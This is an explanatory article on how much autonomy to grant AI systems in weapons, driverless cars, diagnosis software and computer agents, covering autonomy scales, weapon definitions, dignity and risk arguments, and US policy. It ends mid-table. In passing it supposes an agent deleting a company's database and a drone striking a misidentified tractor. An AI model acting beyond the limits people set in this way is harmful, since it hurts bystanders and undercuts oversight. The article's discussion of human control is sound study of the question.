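# How much autonomy to grant AI systems in weapons, vehicles and other high-stakes settings

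## What it means to give a machine autonomy

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean the extent to which a system is designed to perform a given function without a person's involvement. Machines have had some autonomy for decades. An autopilot holds an airliner's height and heading, and guns designed in the 1970s shoot down missiles approaching a warship without an order for each shot. Newer examples include driverless taxis, software that reads medical scans, drones that can find and strike their own targets, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. For each, a designer, commander or regulator has to decide how much the machine may do without being asked, and in most of these settings a mistake can kill someone.

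Much of the disagreement over how much autonomy to grant AI systems is about what words mean. For example, two governments can both oppose "autonomous weapons" but have entirely different machines in mind.

### Four functions and ten steps

A machine can be more autonomous in one part of its work than in another, so it is usually unhelpful to ask whether the whole machine is autonomous. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The collision-avoidance system on most airliners gathers and analyses information and chooses a manoeuvre without help, but the pilot flies it. Cruise control does nearly the reverse, holding a speed that the driver chooses. A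 decision-support system is software that proposes targets, diagnoses or actions for a person to approve or reject. It does most of the gathering and analysing but only part of the choosing.

For the degree of automation the usual yardstick is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and proposed a scale of ten steps. In the wording that became standard after 2000, it runs roughly like this:

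1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
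10. It decides and does everything, and takes no account of the person.

The steps are not evenly spaced. If an operator stops paying attention and doesn't respond, the machine halts at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6.

The scale describes choosing and acting, but the other functions can also be automated to different degrees. A sensor may point where an operator aims it, sweep the area and highlight what looks important, or filter out everything it rates as irrelevant. Analysis can range from plotting a track to giving a single verdict, such as "hostile". Anyone who approves actions at step 5 sees only what these earlier stages let through, so a commander may approve every strike and still depend on software for nearly everything he knows about the target.

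Critics dislike the ladder because it suggests that each gain in automation must bring an equal loss of human control. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) separates the two ideas: automation makes human intervention unnecessary but not impossible, and an army can deploy a fully autonomous system under human control. Better technology changes how much a machine can do alone, but it need not change how much control people should keep over it, which is partly a moral question.

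### The loop and the operating domain

Soldiers and engineers use three terms for the person's position. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, a person can watch and stop the action. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part once the system has started. Steps 1 to 5 of the old scale keep a person in the loop, step 6 puts a person on the loop, and step 10 leaves everyone out of it. Steps 7 to 9 are harder to place because any report comes after the system acts, when it may be too late to stop anything.

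The car industry has a scale of its own, from the engineering standards body SAE International:

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
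| 4 | Drives itself within a set operating domain and can stop safely unaided | Nothing, inside that domain |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

The *operating domain* (the industry term is "operational design domain") is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the designers allow the system to run by itself. A level 4 taxi may drive through a mapped city with nobody in the driver's seat but not be allowed to leave the city. Inside the city, it does the same share of the driving as a level 5 car, which differs only in where it is allowed to go.

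A designer chooses both how much the machine does and where it may do it, and can trade one against the other. A mediocre system may be fit to run alone on a fenced mine road, while a much better one would need supervision in a city centre. Military planners have a similar idea. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy by Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), collects 565 risk questions about autonomous systems and sorts them under 13 headings. Under one heading, operators should be able to adjust the degree of autonomy as conditions and tolerance for risk change. Under another, a mission must not grow so long or cover so much ground that the risk assessment made before launch no longer holds. For example, a drone cleared to hunt tanks over an empty plain for twenty minutes may have reached a town after six hours.

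### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most widely used definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a 2012 directive by the US Department of Defense, which revised it in 2023. *Bounded Autonomy*, by the human-factors researcher Schraagen, quotes the definition in full. It covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. A person has to activate the weapon, and it counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence. The directive calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages a target that an operator has selected, as a guided missile does.

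The problem is the word "select". For example, a soldier arms a landmine and walks away, and it later explodes under whoever steps on it. No operator intervenes or picks the victim, so on a literal reading the mine seems to qualify as autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard classify it as merely automatic because a trigger causes the explosion, and the mine neither pursues a goal nor adjusts to feedback from its surroundings. A computer scientist can defend that distinction, but it depends on the mine's internal workings, which don't matter to a passer-by.

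The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers some guns designed without AI. The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper are last-resort missile-defence guns for warships. Operators set limits on such things as speed and angle of approach, and the gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything within those limits, including friendly craft. Sailors supervise the gun and can disable it. Navies have used these guns for decades with little of the alarm that the phrase "autonomous weapon" now causes.

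Schraagen points out that the gun's target is selected at two moments. People select when they program the target profile and set its limits, and the gun selects when it locks on to a particular missile. The analysts Scharre and Horowitz tried to save the definition by reserving it for weapons that attack a general class of target across a wide area. Their example is the Harpy, a loitering munition that circles over a region until it detects something like an enemy radar and then dives on it. Schraagen replies that people programmed those parameters too, so the Harpy differs from a guided missile only in degree. He would use the term "bounded autonomy" for all of these weapons, meaning that people set the mission and its constraints and the platform acts within them.

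He is right that human choices lie behind every such weapon, but when he concludes that autonomous weapons differ from others only in degree, he overlooks what the operator knows at launch. With a guided missile, someone has chosen the target. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster A News put it in a survey of the debate. An attacker's legal duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm to bystanders depend on that kind of knowledge. This is a good reason to keep separating autonomous weapons from others, even though the boundary is unclear.

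Other governments define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve official definitions. France in 2016 required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and added that no such weapon existed. China in 2018 listed five features, among them that nobody can stop the device once it has started, that it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Probably no army would want such a weapon, so a ban in those terms would require its signatories to give up almost nothing. A ban in the American terms would require them to remove the guns from their ships, unless it made exceptions. These definitions are therefore negotiating positions as much as descriptions. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, decide by consensus and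 have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026, A News reported, they gave their expert group two more years and left open whether any new rules would be legally binding.

### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a decision developers make rather than something a machine acquires as it gets better. Developers can decide differently for the same machine. The paper's levels describe the role left to the user. To show that nothing else has to change, the paper uses the same AI model, tools and computer at every level, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

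As an *operator*, the user plans and does the work, and the agent helps when called, for example by suggesting search terms or completing a line of code. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the work with the agent. Either can draft the plan, and the user can edit the agent's output or take over its task at any time. As a *consultant*, the user gives preferences and expertise when the agent, which now leads the work, asks for them. The user can pause the agent or request changes but cannot take over. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it cannot get past an obstacle, such as a login page, or needs approval for a consequential step. At the top level, the user is an *observer*, who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch but does not steer the agent before it delivers a finished report.

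Since the model is equally capable in all five versions, its capability does not determine its level of autonomy. Even a system that tops every benchmark has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a much weaker system can have a great deal if its task is simple and well defined. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which depends on the tools the system can use. A program that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision and do little harm. By the same distinction, an armed drone has more agency than a surveillance drone that flies with identical software, but no more autonomy.

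*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test AI agents, instead defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it an ability to measure. This definition implies that a more autonomous product is simply more advanced, and that a company wastes some of the product's capacity by restricting it. If autonomy is a permission, however, someone granted it and can be asked to explain that decision.

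Autonomy is only partly independent of capability. A designer can always allow a machine to do less than it is able to, but allowing it to do more than it can do well is negligent. The test that Feng and colleagues propose reflects this dependence. An examiner first runs the agent with no help and rates it at the top level if it reaches a set score. If it falls short, the examiner adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes, and the least help it needs to pass determines its level. The test therefore measures how much autonomy the agent's capability can support. Capability sets an upper limit, and the designer chooses how far below it to stay, as an organisation does when it sets permission levels for its software.

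### A drone, a car and a diagnosis system

Three hypothetical machines illustrate why that choice matters: a drone that can recognise and strike armoured vehicles, a car that can drive on mapped city streets in fair weather, and a diagnosis system that reads chest scans for signs of cancer. In each example, the machine's abilities stay the same and only the person's role changes.

| The person | Drone | Car | Diagnosis system |
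|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each act | An officer orders or refuses each strike | The driver confirms each lane change | A radiologist accepts or rejects each finding |
| Approves only what the machine refers | The drone strikes vehicles in a set area, but asks first if it detects people nearby | The car drives, and calls a remote operator when it is stuck | The software signs off clear scans and refers doubtful ones |
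| Can veto | The drone announces a target and strikes after 20 seconds unless stopped | The car changes lane unless the driver intervenes | The report goes out after a day unless the radiologist objects |
| Observes | The operator has a log and an off-switch | The passenger has a stop button | The hospital reviews the figures each month |

Requiring a person to approve each act can be too slow, although it sounds safest. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a driver can approve larger manoeuvres but not each touch of the brakes. A drone that needs an officer's consent cannot act when the enemy jams the radio link. The less obvious danger is that people start approving out of habit. Suppose the diagnosis system misreads 20 scans in every 1,000, and a radiologist who studies each one catches 15 of the errors, so five reach patients. If after some months the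 same radiologist agrees with whatever appears on the screen, all 20 get through, even though the software is no worse and a human still formally decides every case. Feng and colleagues count this rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of their approver level, where requests are rarer and the user is less involved in the work.

When the machine chooses which decisions to refer to a person, this safeguard depends on how well it chooses, and it will not refer mistakes it cannot recognise. A drone that mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle, with high confidence and nobody else in view, will not refer the decision. Nor will a diagnosis system that wrongly finds a scan perfectly clear. Referral catches cases where the machine is uncertain, which only partly overlap with cases where it is wrong.

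A veto keeps a person on the loop, but that role is harder than it seems. The driver must notice a failure that the car has not signalled, understand it, and act within a second or two, after perhaps an uneventful hour. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter in the American aviation regulator's design standard, requires designers to give users an active role at every level of automation, because people cannot stay aware of a system passively. It warns that users who are too little involved may understand important information less well, respond more slowly in an emergency and, in the long run, lose skill. A radiologist who could once catch 15 errors in 20 may no longer be able to after five years of merely letting reports go out.

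An observer can do even less, because the off-switch stops everything, including what was going well, and a car that halts in a fast lane creates a new hazard. Errors also accumulate when nobody corrects them. If a task takes 50 steps and the machine has an independent 99 percent chance of getting each one right, it completes the task without error only about 61 percent of the time. In the hospital, a single flaw affects every patient until someone notices it in the monthly figures. The drone's error may be impossible to undo.

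Still, observing is sometimes the right role for a person. Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make exceptions for closed environments from which no harm can escape and for tasks where human intervention makes the result worse. The first exception doesn't apply to battlefields, which are never closed. The second is harder to dismiss, because it may well cover the warship's gun when a missile is seconds away, and it would cover a diagnosis system that outperformed the doctors who overrule it.

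Four views dominate the argument over how much autonomy machines should have. Some people hold that certain decisions, above all the decision to kill, must stay under meaningful human control however good the machine becomes. Others, including the United States government, think that commanders' judgement under the existing law of war is a sufficient safeguard and that no ban is needed. A third group would let the machine decide wherever it makes fewer deadly mistakes than people do. Many engineers would grant autonomy in stages, allowing a system to do less than it is capable of until the evidence of safety justifies the next step.

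## The view that some decisions must stay with people

The central argument for leaving the decision to kill to people is that letting a machine choose the victim violates that person's dignity, however accurate the machine is.

Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns gave the argument most of its present form. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, helped found a committee that has campaigned for limits on armed robots since 2009. Heyns, a lawyer, was the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, an independent expert who reported to its Human Rights Council.

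### The argument from dignity

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, starts from the human rights to life and to due process. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, in war as in peace.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless someone has considered the life at stake and judged that the rules permit taking it in these circumstances.
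3. Only a human being can give a life that consideration and answer for the result.
4. People who hold authority to use lethal force may pass it only to others who can bear the responsibility.
5. Therefore nobody may give a machine the authority to start using lethal force, whatever its record.

Asaro illustrates why applying a rule takes judgement with the case of civilians who join in the fighting. They lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, which Red Cross guidance defines by three conditions. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or to kill or injure protected people; it must cause the harm directly, in one step; and its purpose must be to help one side at the expense of the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a drain, and an observer has to work out what he intends before applying the guidance.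 Asaro concludes that the law of war gives soldiers a duty to deliberate, not just to apply a formula.

He has two reasons for thinking that only humans can do this. The first is that no known program could weigh incompatible readings of the law and learn from the conflict between them. That was a safe claim in 2012, but it is weaker now that language models can set out rival readings of a statute on request. The second reason does not depend on technology. He thinks human judgement is part of justice itself, so a machine would not be an acceptable substitute however well it performed. By analogy, a defendant has a right to a judge, and a program that predicted verdicts perfectly would not satisfy that right.

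The argument about delegating authority comes from the chain of command. A general can delegate the use of force to a captain, and the captain to a private, because each of them can be responsible for it and each superior must supervise the person below. A machine cannot be responsible, so the delegation has to stop with a person.

Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) adopts Asaro's argument and describes what the decision-maker must be like. A human being has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. Heyns argues that machines should not have power over human life and death because they "lack morality and mortality". A soldier can die himself and can understand what it means to take a life. He can also hold his fire when the law would let him shoot. Heyns's objection covers the killing of enemy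 fighters as well as civilians, because the wrong lies in a machine making the decision.

This argument does not cover every machine that can cause a death. Heyns observes that robots already affect life and death in surgery and rescue work, but that none of them decides to kill. The argument also excludes software that misses a tumour and a driverless taxi that hits a cyclist, since the taxi has made a driving error and no one authorised it to choose a victim. Asaro would, however, extend his reasoning to automated decisions that override other human rights, such as decisions to arrest people, deport them or deny them health care. On his view, a hospital could let a program read scans but not let it refuse treatment.

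The demand for individual consideration is the premise most open to dispute. A court examines what the accused did, but a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy in uniform without considering what that person has done. Combatants don't seem to get anything like due process. Asaro replies that telling combatants from civilians involves more than sorting them, because it includes considering the lives that might be lost. The legal scholars Anderson and Waxman, who oppose a ban, objected that people either accept the underlying moral principle or don't. Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which assumes human agents throughout.

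Asaro may be right that the law requires human judgement, but that may not establish his conclusion that every use of force needs an informed human decision. A commander might supply the required judgement when launching the weapon. Asaro adds that a human presence is not enough, because a badly trained person approving a stream of targets under time pressure may be "no better than an automaton".

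### What the Red Cross would prohibit and restrict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, allows the judgement to come earlier. It has called for new binding rules since 2021 and sets out its current case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The case is mainly legal, although the paper also calls weapons that target people ethically unacceptable.

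Unlike Heyns, the ICRC holds that the person who launches the weapon, not the weapon itself, always makes the decision to attack. But that person knows little about what it will strike. The weapon strikes when what its sensors detect matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle, so its user must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. That is feasible only if the number of possible outcomes is small.

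The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that would prohibit two classes of autonomous weapon:

- **Unpredictable weapons**, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or because of how an army uses them. Likely examples are weapons that incorporate machine learning, especially if their behaviour can change after launch, and some kinds of swarm.
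- **Weapons that target people**, meaning those that an army designs or uses to apply force to human beings directly.

It would restrict all other autonomous weapons in five ways:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military "by nature", such as warships and military radars.
- **Duration and area:** limits on how long the weapon operates and how much ground it covers.
- **Scale:** limits on such things as the number of attacks it can make.
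- **Situation:** use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, a user who can watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The limit on targets follows from how quickly their legal status can change. A warship is a military objective throughout a war, but a school becomes one only under particular conditions, such as when troops are firing from it. A soldier who is wounded or surrenders is protected immediately, but a target profile fixed at launch may not account for the change. Whether better software could handle such changes is a separate, technical question.

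Under these rules, a drone that recognises armoured vehicles could hunt them over an empty plain for a set time, with a cap on its strikes and an operator able to stop it. It could not operate near a town, attack pickup trucks that fighters had borrowed, or target infantry. Guns that defend warships from missiles would still be allowed. The ICRC finds that armies already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way: against missiles, radars and ships, away from civilians and under supervision. It worries that armies are starting to relax these limits as they adopt AI targeting, swarms and loitering munitions. It wants states to act early, as they did in 1995 when they outlawed blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. With landmines, states tried restrictions in 1980 and 1996 before most agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

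### What campaigners and the Holy See add

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to A News. Human Rights Watch says in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) that any autonomous weapon outside the ban should operate only with meaningful human control.

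The two tests can lead to different results when a weapon is predictable but nobody can stop it. For example, a munition might reliably attack any tank in an empty valley for one hour, with no way to recall it. The ICRC's rules could permit this munition if recall was not feasible and it disabled itself at the end of the hour. The campaigners' test might well prohibit it, depending on how much influence "meaningful" requires. Because the phrase is vague, it is easier to build a large coalition around it, but also harder to tell what the members have agreed to.

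Days before the November review conference, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked states to negotiate a treaty within one year, in a joint statement in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). States instead agreed to extend talks for two years, which Stop Killer Robots called a "watered-down mandate", according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

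The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, goes further than either, and its reasoning is closest to that of Asaro and Heyns. It gave the same conference a position paper dated 19 November 2026. Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, quotes the paper's central claim that machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement takes conscience and the recognition of others as people. According to RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish-language account of the paper, the Holy See wants to prohibit systems that select human targets and systems that could be expected to cause incidental casualties. It also wants a moratorium on developing and using any lethal autonomous weapons until states agree on binding rules.

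The paper is also strict about what counts as control, in terms Asaro would recognise. According to RIIAL, it requires that officers have a real opportunity to question and refuse a machine's recommendation, and it treats supervision as nominal if operations move too fast for that. Control must also continue when communications fail, so a drone that carries on alone once the enemy jams its radio link would presumably not qualify.

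Pope Leo XIV has applied the principle beyond weapons. In October 2026, he said that some decisions must never pass to AI, and that decisions affecting life, liberty and the use of force must always have effective and informed human oversight (El Diario de Sonora, *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales*, 2026). He also warned against giving AI systems legal personality, because people who suffer harm would then confront a faceless entity instead of a responsible human.

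### Artillery and mines

One objection is that war was never dignified. A gunner several miles away fires a shell at people he has never seen, and it is hard to see how this respects them more than killing them with an autonomous drone would. Heyns replies that the wrong lies in how the decision to kill was made, not in how the victim died. An officer ordered the shelling and has to live with it. The ICRC would add that the officer chose the target, the time and the place.

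This works well for aimed fire but less well for Asaro's demand that someone make an informed decision about the lives at stake each time. Suppose an artillery battery shells a wood because enemy troops are probably in it, and no one has considered any particular person there. Either the shelling fails his standard too, along with a good deal of ordinary warfare, or it is enough to decide on a place and a time. If that is enough, an officer who sends a drone to attack any tanks it finds in the same wood over the next ten minutes has made a similar decision. The two cases differ in how much could change between the decision and the strike. That difference is a strong reason to limit how long an autonomous weapon runs and how far it ranges, but a weaker reason to ban it.

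Supporters of the dignity argument do not defend mines. Heyns, following Asaro, says that states banned them partly because they kill without a human decision. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, although Taddeo and Blanchard would call them merely automatic. But in its history of the 1997 treaty, the ICRC says that states banned mines because they kill indiscriminately. There is no comparable ban on anti-vehicle mines, which also kill drivers and passengers whom no person selected. So although the treaty is a good precedent for protecting people from weapons that trigger themselves, it is poor evidence that governments accepted the dignity argument.

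### If the machine kills fewer civilians

Suppose an army makes 1,000 drone strikes, which would kill 20 civilians if the drones act alone and 30 if officers approve each strike. Anyone who would still forbid the drones from acting alone has to justify the ten additional deaths to the victims' families.

Heyns grants, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons could obey the law and save lives on average. But if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, he says, nothing else can justify using one. Similarly, according to RIIAL, the Holy See's paper argues that obeying the law of war is necessary but leaves open whether anyone may delegate lethal force.

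Asaro argues that no one has to make this choice. If software tells civilians from soldiers better than people can, an army can use it to advise a person who still decides. He adds that many human errors in war come from fear and stress, and that remote control already reduces both by taking soldiers out of danger. This is a good reply as long as a person advised by the software does at least as well as the software alone. It does not avoid the ten deaths if there are only seconds to act, or if officers overrule good advice more often than bad.

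Heyns gives a less familiar reply, which is that a count of mistakes leaves out the lawful killings that soldiers decline to carry out. The law of war generally allows soldiers to shoot a sleeping sentry or a conscript running back to his own lines, but some refuse. A drone with a perfect legal record might kill both. Heyns fears that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never do more than that, though he concedes that human soldiers also bring "a capacity for depravity" to war. But this argument turns dignity back into a question about outcomes, because an engineer could program a drone to spare sleeping sentries, and someone would then have to count how often soldiers show mercy and how often they commit atrocities.

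Heyns also says that the leaders who had personally taken the central decisions of the two world wars went on to found the United Nations, and that by the time he wrote, nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. He credits this partly to the insistence that humans answer for killing, but nuclear deterrence could explain the absence of another global war at least as well.

Neither Asaro nor Heyns says how many extra deaths would be too many, and an absolute prohibition cannot include such a number. People who reject torture whatever the stakes will not find that strange. But someone who would refuse the drones if they would save ten lives, and accept them if they would save ten thousand, does not support an absolute prohibition. They give great weight to human decision, which is a more flexible position and probably a more common one.

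### Guns that shoot at missiles

The dignity argument does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because a missile has no dignity to violate. Asaro says negotiators can clearly define which weapons to ban and then debate borderline cases such as missile defences, armour that explodes outwards to stop a shell, and supervised systems. The ICRC's rules would permit the guns for the reasons already given.

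Targets with people inside, such as a piloted aircraft that flies within the gun's limits, are much harder. Warships are military by nature, so an autonomous weapon that hunted them in open water could satisfy all of the ICRC's restrictions and still kill two hundred sailors whom no human had picked out. This is legally coherent because a ship's status is more stable than a soldier's, but it is hard to see why a sailor's dignity requires a human decision any less than an infantryman's does. Asaro's definition covers any potentially lethal force and would include such a weapon. The rule against targeting people "directly" is therefore a compromise. It protects people where the law is hardest to apply and lets navies keep most of the weapons they already have, but anyone who fully accepted the dignity argument would have to extend the rule to targets with people inside.

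### The same conclusion for software, from risk

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, call for a similar prohibition on computer programs. They rank AI agents by how much control people have given up. At the lowest level, a language model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model determines which branch of the program runs, calls tools such as a search engine, and controls whether the program takes another step. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance.

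Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises with each increase in autonomy. For example, a model that can only write may produce a false sentence. With access to an email account, it can send that sentence to a thousand customers, and if it can write and run its own code, it may do things that its developers never thought to rule out. They assess the benefits and risks at each level in terms of values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would outweigh the foreseeable harm. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people recognised the false alarm by comparing the report with other warning systems.

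This argument, like Asaro's, concludes that people must keep the final say, but it doesn't rest on dignity, since an agent that deletes a company's database violates no one's dignity. It depends on facts about how agents fail, so new facts could defeat it. It also doesn't show that the highest level of autonomy is never worthwhile, because benefits may rise along with risk and the right precautions may contain the harm. Feng and colleagues rely on this point when they make an exception for closed environments. Coding agents now write and run code every day, usually within permissions that a person has set, so whether the prohibition covers them depends on which limits count. Someone persuaded only by the argument from risk should be willing to lift the prohibition once an agent has passed enough tests in tight enough confinement, whereas Asaro would reject an autonomous weapon even if it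 had a perfect record.

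## The view that commanders' judgement is enough and no ban is needed

The United States government holds that a human decides to use force when a commander sends an autonomous weapon into a place where it may attack. US policy therefore does not prohibit such weapons, although some news reports have said it does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Asaro and Heyns object to a machine making the decision to kill, but American officials deny that the machine makes that decision. The Red Cross agrees with them on this point but concludes that commanders need new binding limits, whereas the United States has long argued that existing law is enough.

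That law binds the people who use a weapon, whatever the weapon is. An officer who may not shell a crowded market may not send a drone to attack it, and cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on the operator and the chain of command. On this view, a ban is not needed to outlaw the attack on the market, which is already illegal, and would take away weapons that commanders could use lawfully elsewhere.

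Supporters of this view also argue that if a person had to approve every shot, soldiers would lose the use of some weapons when they needed them most, because an attack was arriving too fast or the enemy had cut the radio link.

### Attacks that arrive too fast

Suppose a warship's radar detects a low-flying missile 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 83 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes 28. A last-resort gun with a range of two kilometres has less than seven seconds to stop the slower missile and about two to stop the faster one. In that time, a sailor who had to approve the shot would need to read the display, rule out a friendly aircraft and press a button before the gun could fire.

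Attackers can make this harder by sending many missiles at once, which soldiers call a saturation attack. If ten of the faster missiles arrive together, a crew has less than three seconds for each, even counting from the first radar contact. Bases under rocket fire have a similar problem. A rocket fired from ten kilometres away is in the air for about 45 seconds. In that time the defenders must track it, work out where it will land and launch an interceptor, which one officer might manage for a single rocket but not for thirty.

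In these cases, the captain has to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether the threat justifies switching the gun to its automatic mode. That decision covers anything that flies at the ship fast and close, not a particular missile. This is reasonable because little besides missiles and the occasional friendly aircraft behaves like that, and there are usually few civilians nearby.

The argument from speed is convincing for these guns, but it does little to settle whether a ban is needed, because the Red Cross would allow them anyway. It is much weaker for weapons that search for targets. An officer who sends a drone to hunt tanks can usually choose when to attack, and isn't facing a missile seconds from impact. A broader version of the argument is that an army that waits for human approval will lose if the enemy's whole force finds and strikes targets at machine speed. That could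 justify almost any degree of autonomy, but it depends on a prediction about what rivals will build and how well it will work.

### Jamming and the radio link

Most military drones are of little use without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the operator needs a continuous link to fly the drone, identify targets and fire. An enemy can jam the signal with radio noise, and hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can block it. The drone then crashes or drifts off course. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so a method that defeats jamming would be extremely valuable. It might also save labour, since a strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people.

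Software can help in two ways. In the first, the operator picks out a tank on the screen while the link still works, and the drone follows that tank by itself if the link fails. Because a person has chosen the target, this counts as a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition. In the second, the drone flies beyond signal range with instructions to find and attack tanks, and nobody has seen the tank it hits.

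It is unclear how far armies have gone with the second method. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. It says no one has fielded a fully autonomous drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest. But it also says Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". The claim that no one has done so is more cautious and probably safer to rely on.

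Jamming is therefore a weaker reason for autonomous weapons than it seems. In many cases a weapon can still follow a target that an operator has already chosen, and some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which reduces their range. The case for full autonomy is strongest when no operator could have seen the target before the link failed, for example a mobile radar far behind the front that switches on for a few minutes at a time.

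Jamming also prevents human supervision. A sailor beside a ship's gun can turn it off, but nobody can recall a drone that has lost its link, so commanders have to make all their judgements about its attacks before launch. Accepting autonomy for the gun because a person can stop it therefore gives no reason to accept it for the drone.

CSIS also makes a moral argument for keeping soldiers out of danger. After enemy fire brought down an American F-15E over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. This is a reason to take the crew out of the aircraft, but remote piloting does that without any autonomy as long as the communications link holds.

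### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012. The original Directive 3000.09 aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. A revision in January 2023 responded to new technology and changes in the department but left the core of the policy alone, according to the official news article *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

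The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to lethal and non-lethal weapons but not to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines. Because mines are excluded, the department does not have to decide whether a mine "selects" its victim.

Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow its commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop or manual control of the weapon. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Whoever authorises or operates it must also take appropriate care and obey the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may fire).

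An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials, twice:

1. **Before formal development**, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examine the design. It must allow for human judgement and take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must keep its attacks within the intended time and area, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. The officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
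2. **Before fielding**, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials look at results. They check that the weapon has performed under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand it and switch it off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. They also need a way to monitor the weapon in use and a completed legal review.

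An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially. For example, a drone approved for hunting tanks in a desert would presumably need both approvals again before an army used it against trucks in a city.

The U.S. Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review. Applied to five hypothetical weapons, its rules work out roughly as follows:

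| Weapon | Classification | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| A drone sent after one particular column of tanks | Semi-autonomous, because an operator selected that group | Not needed |
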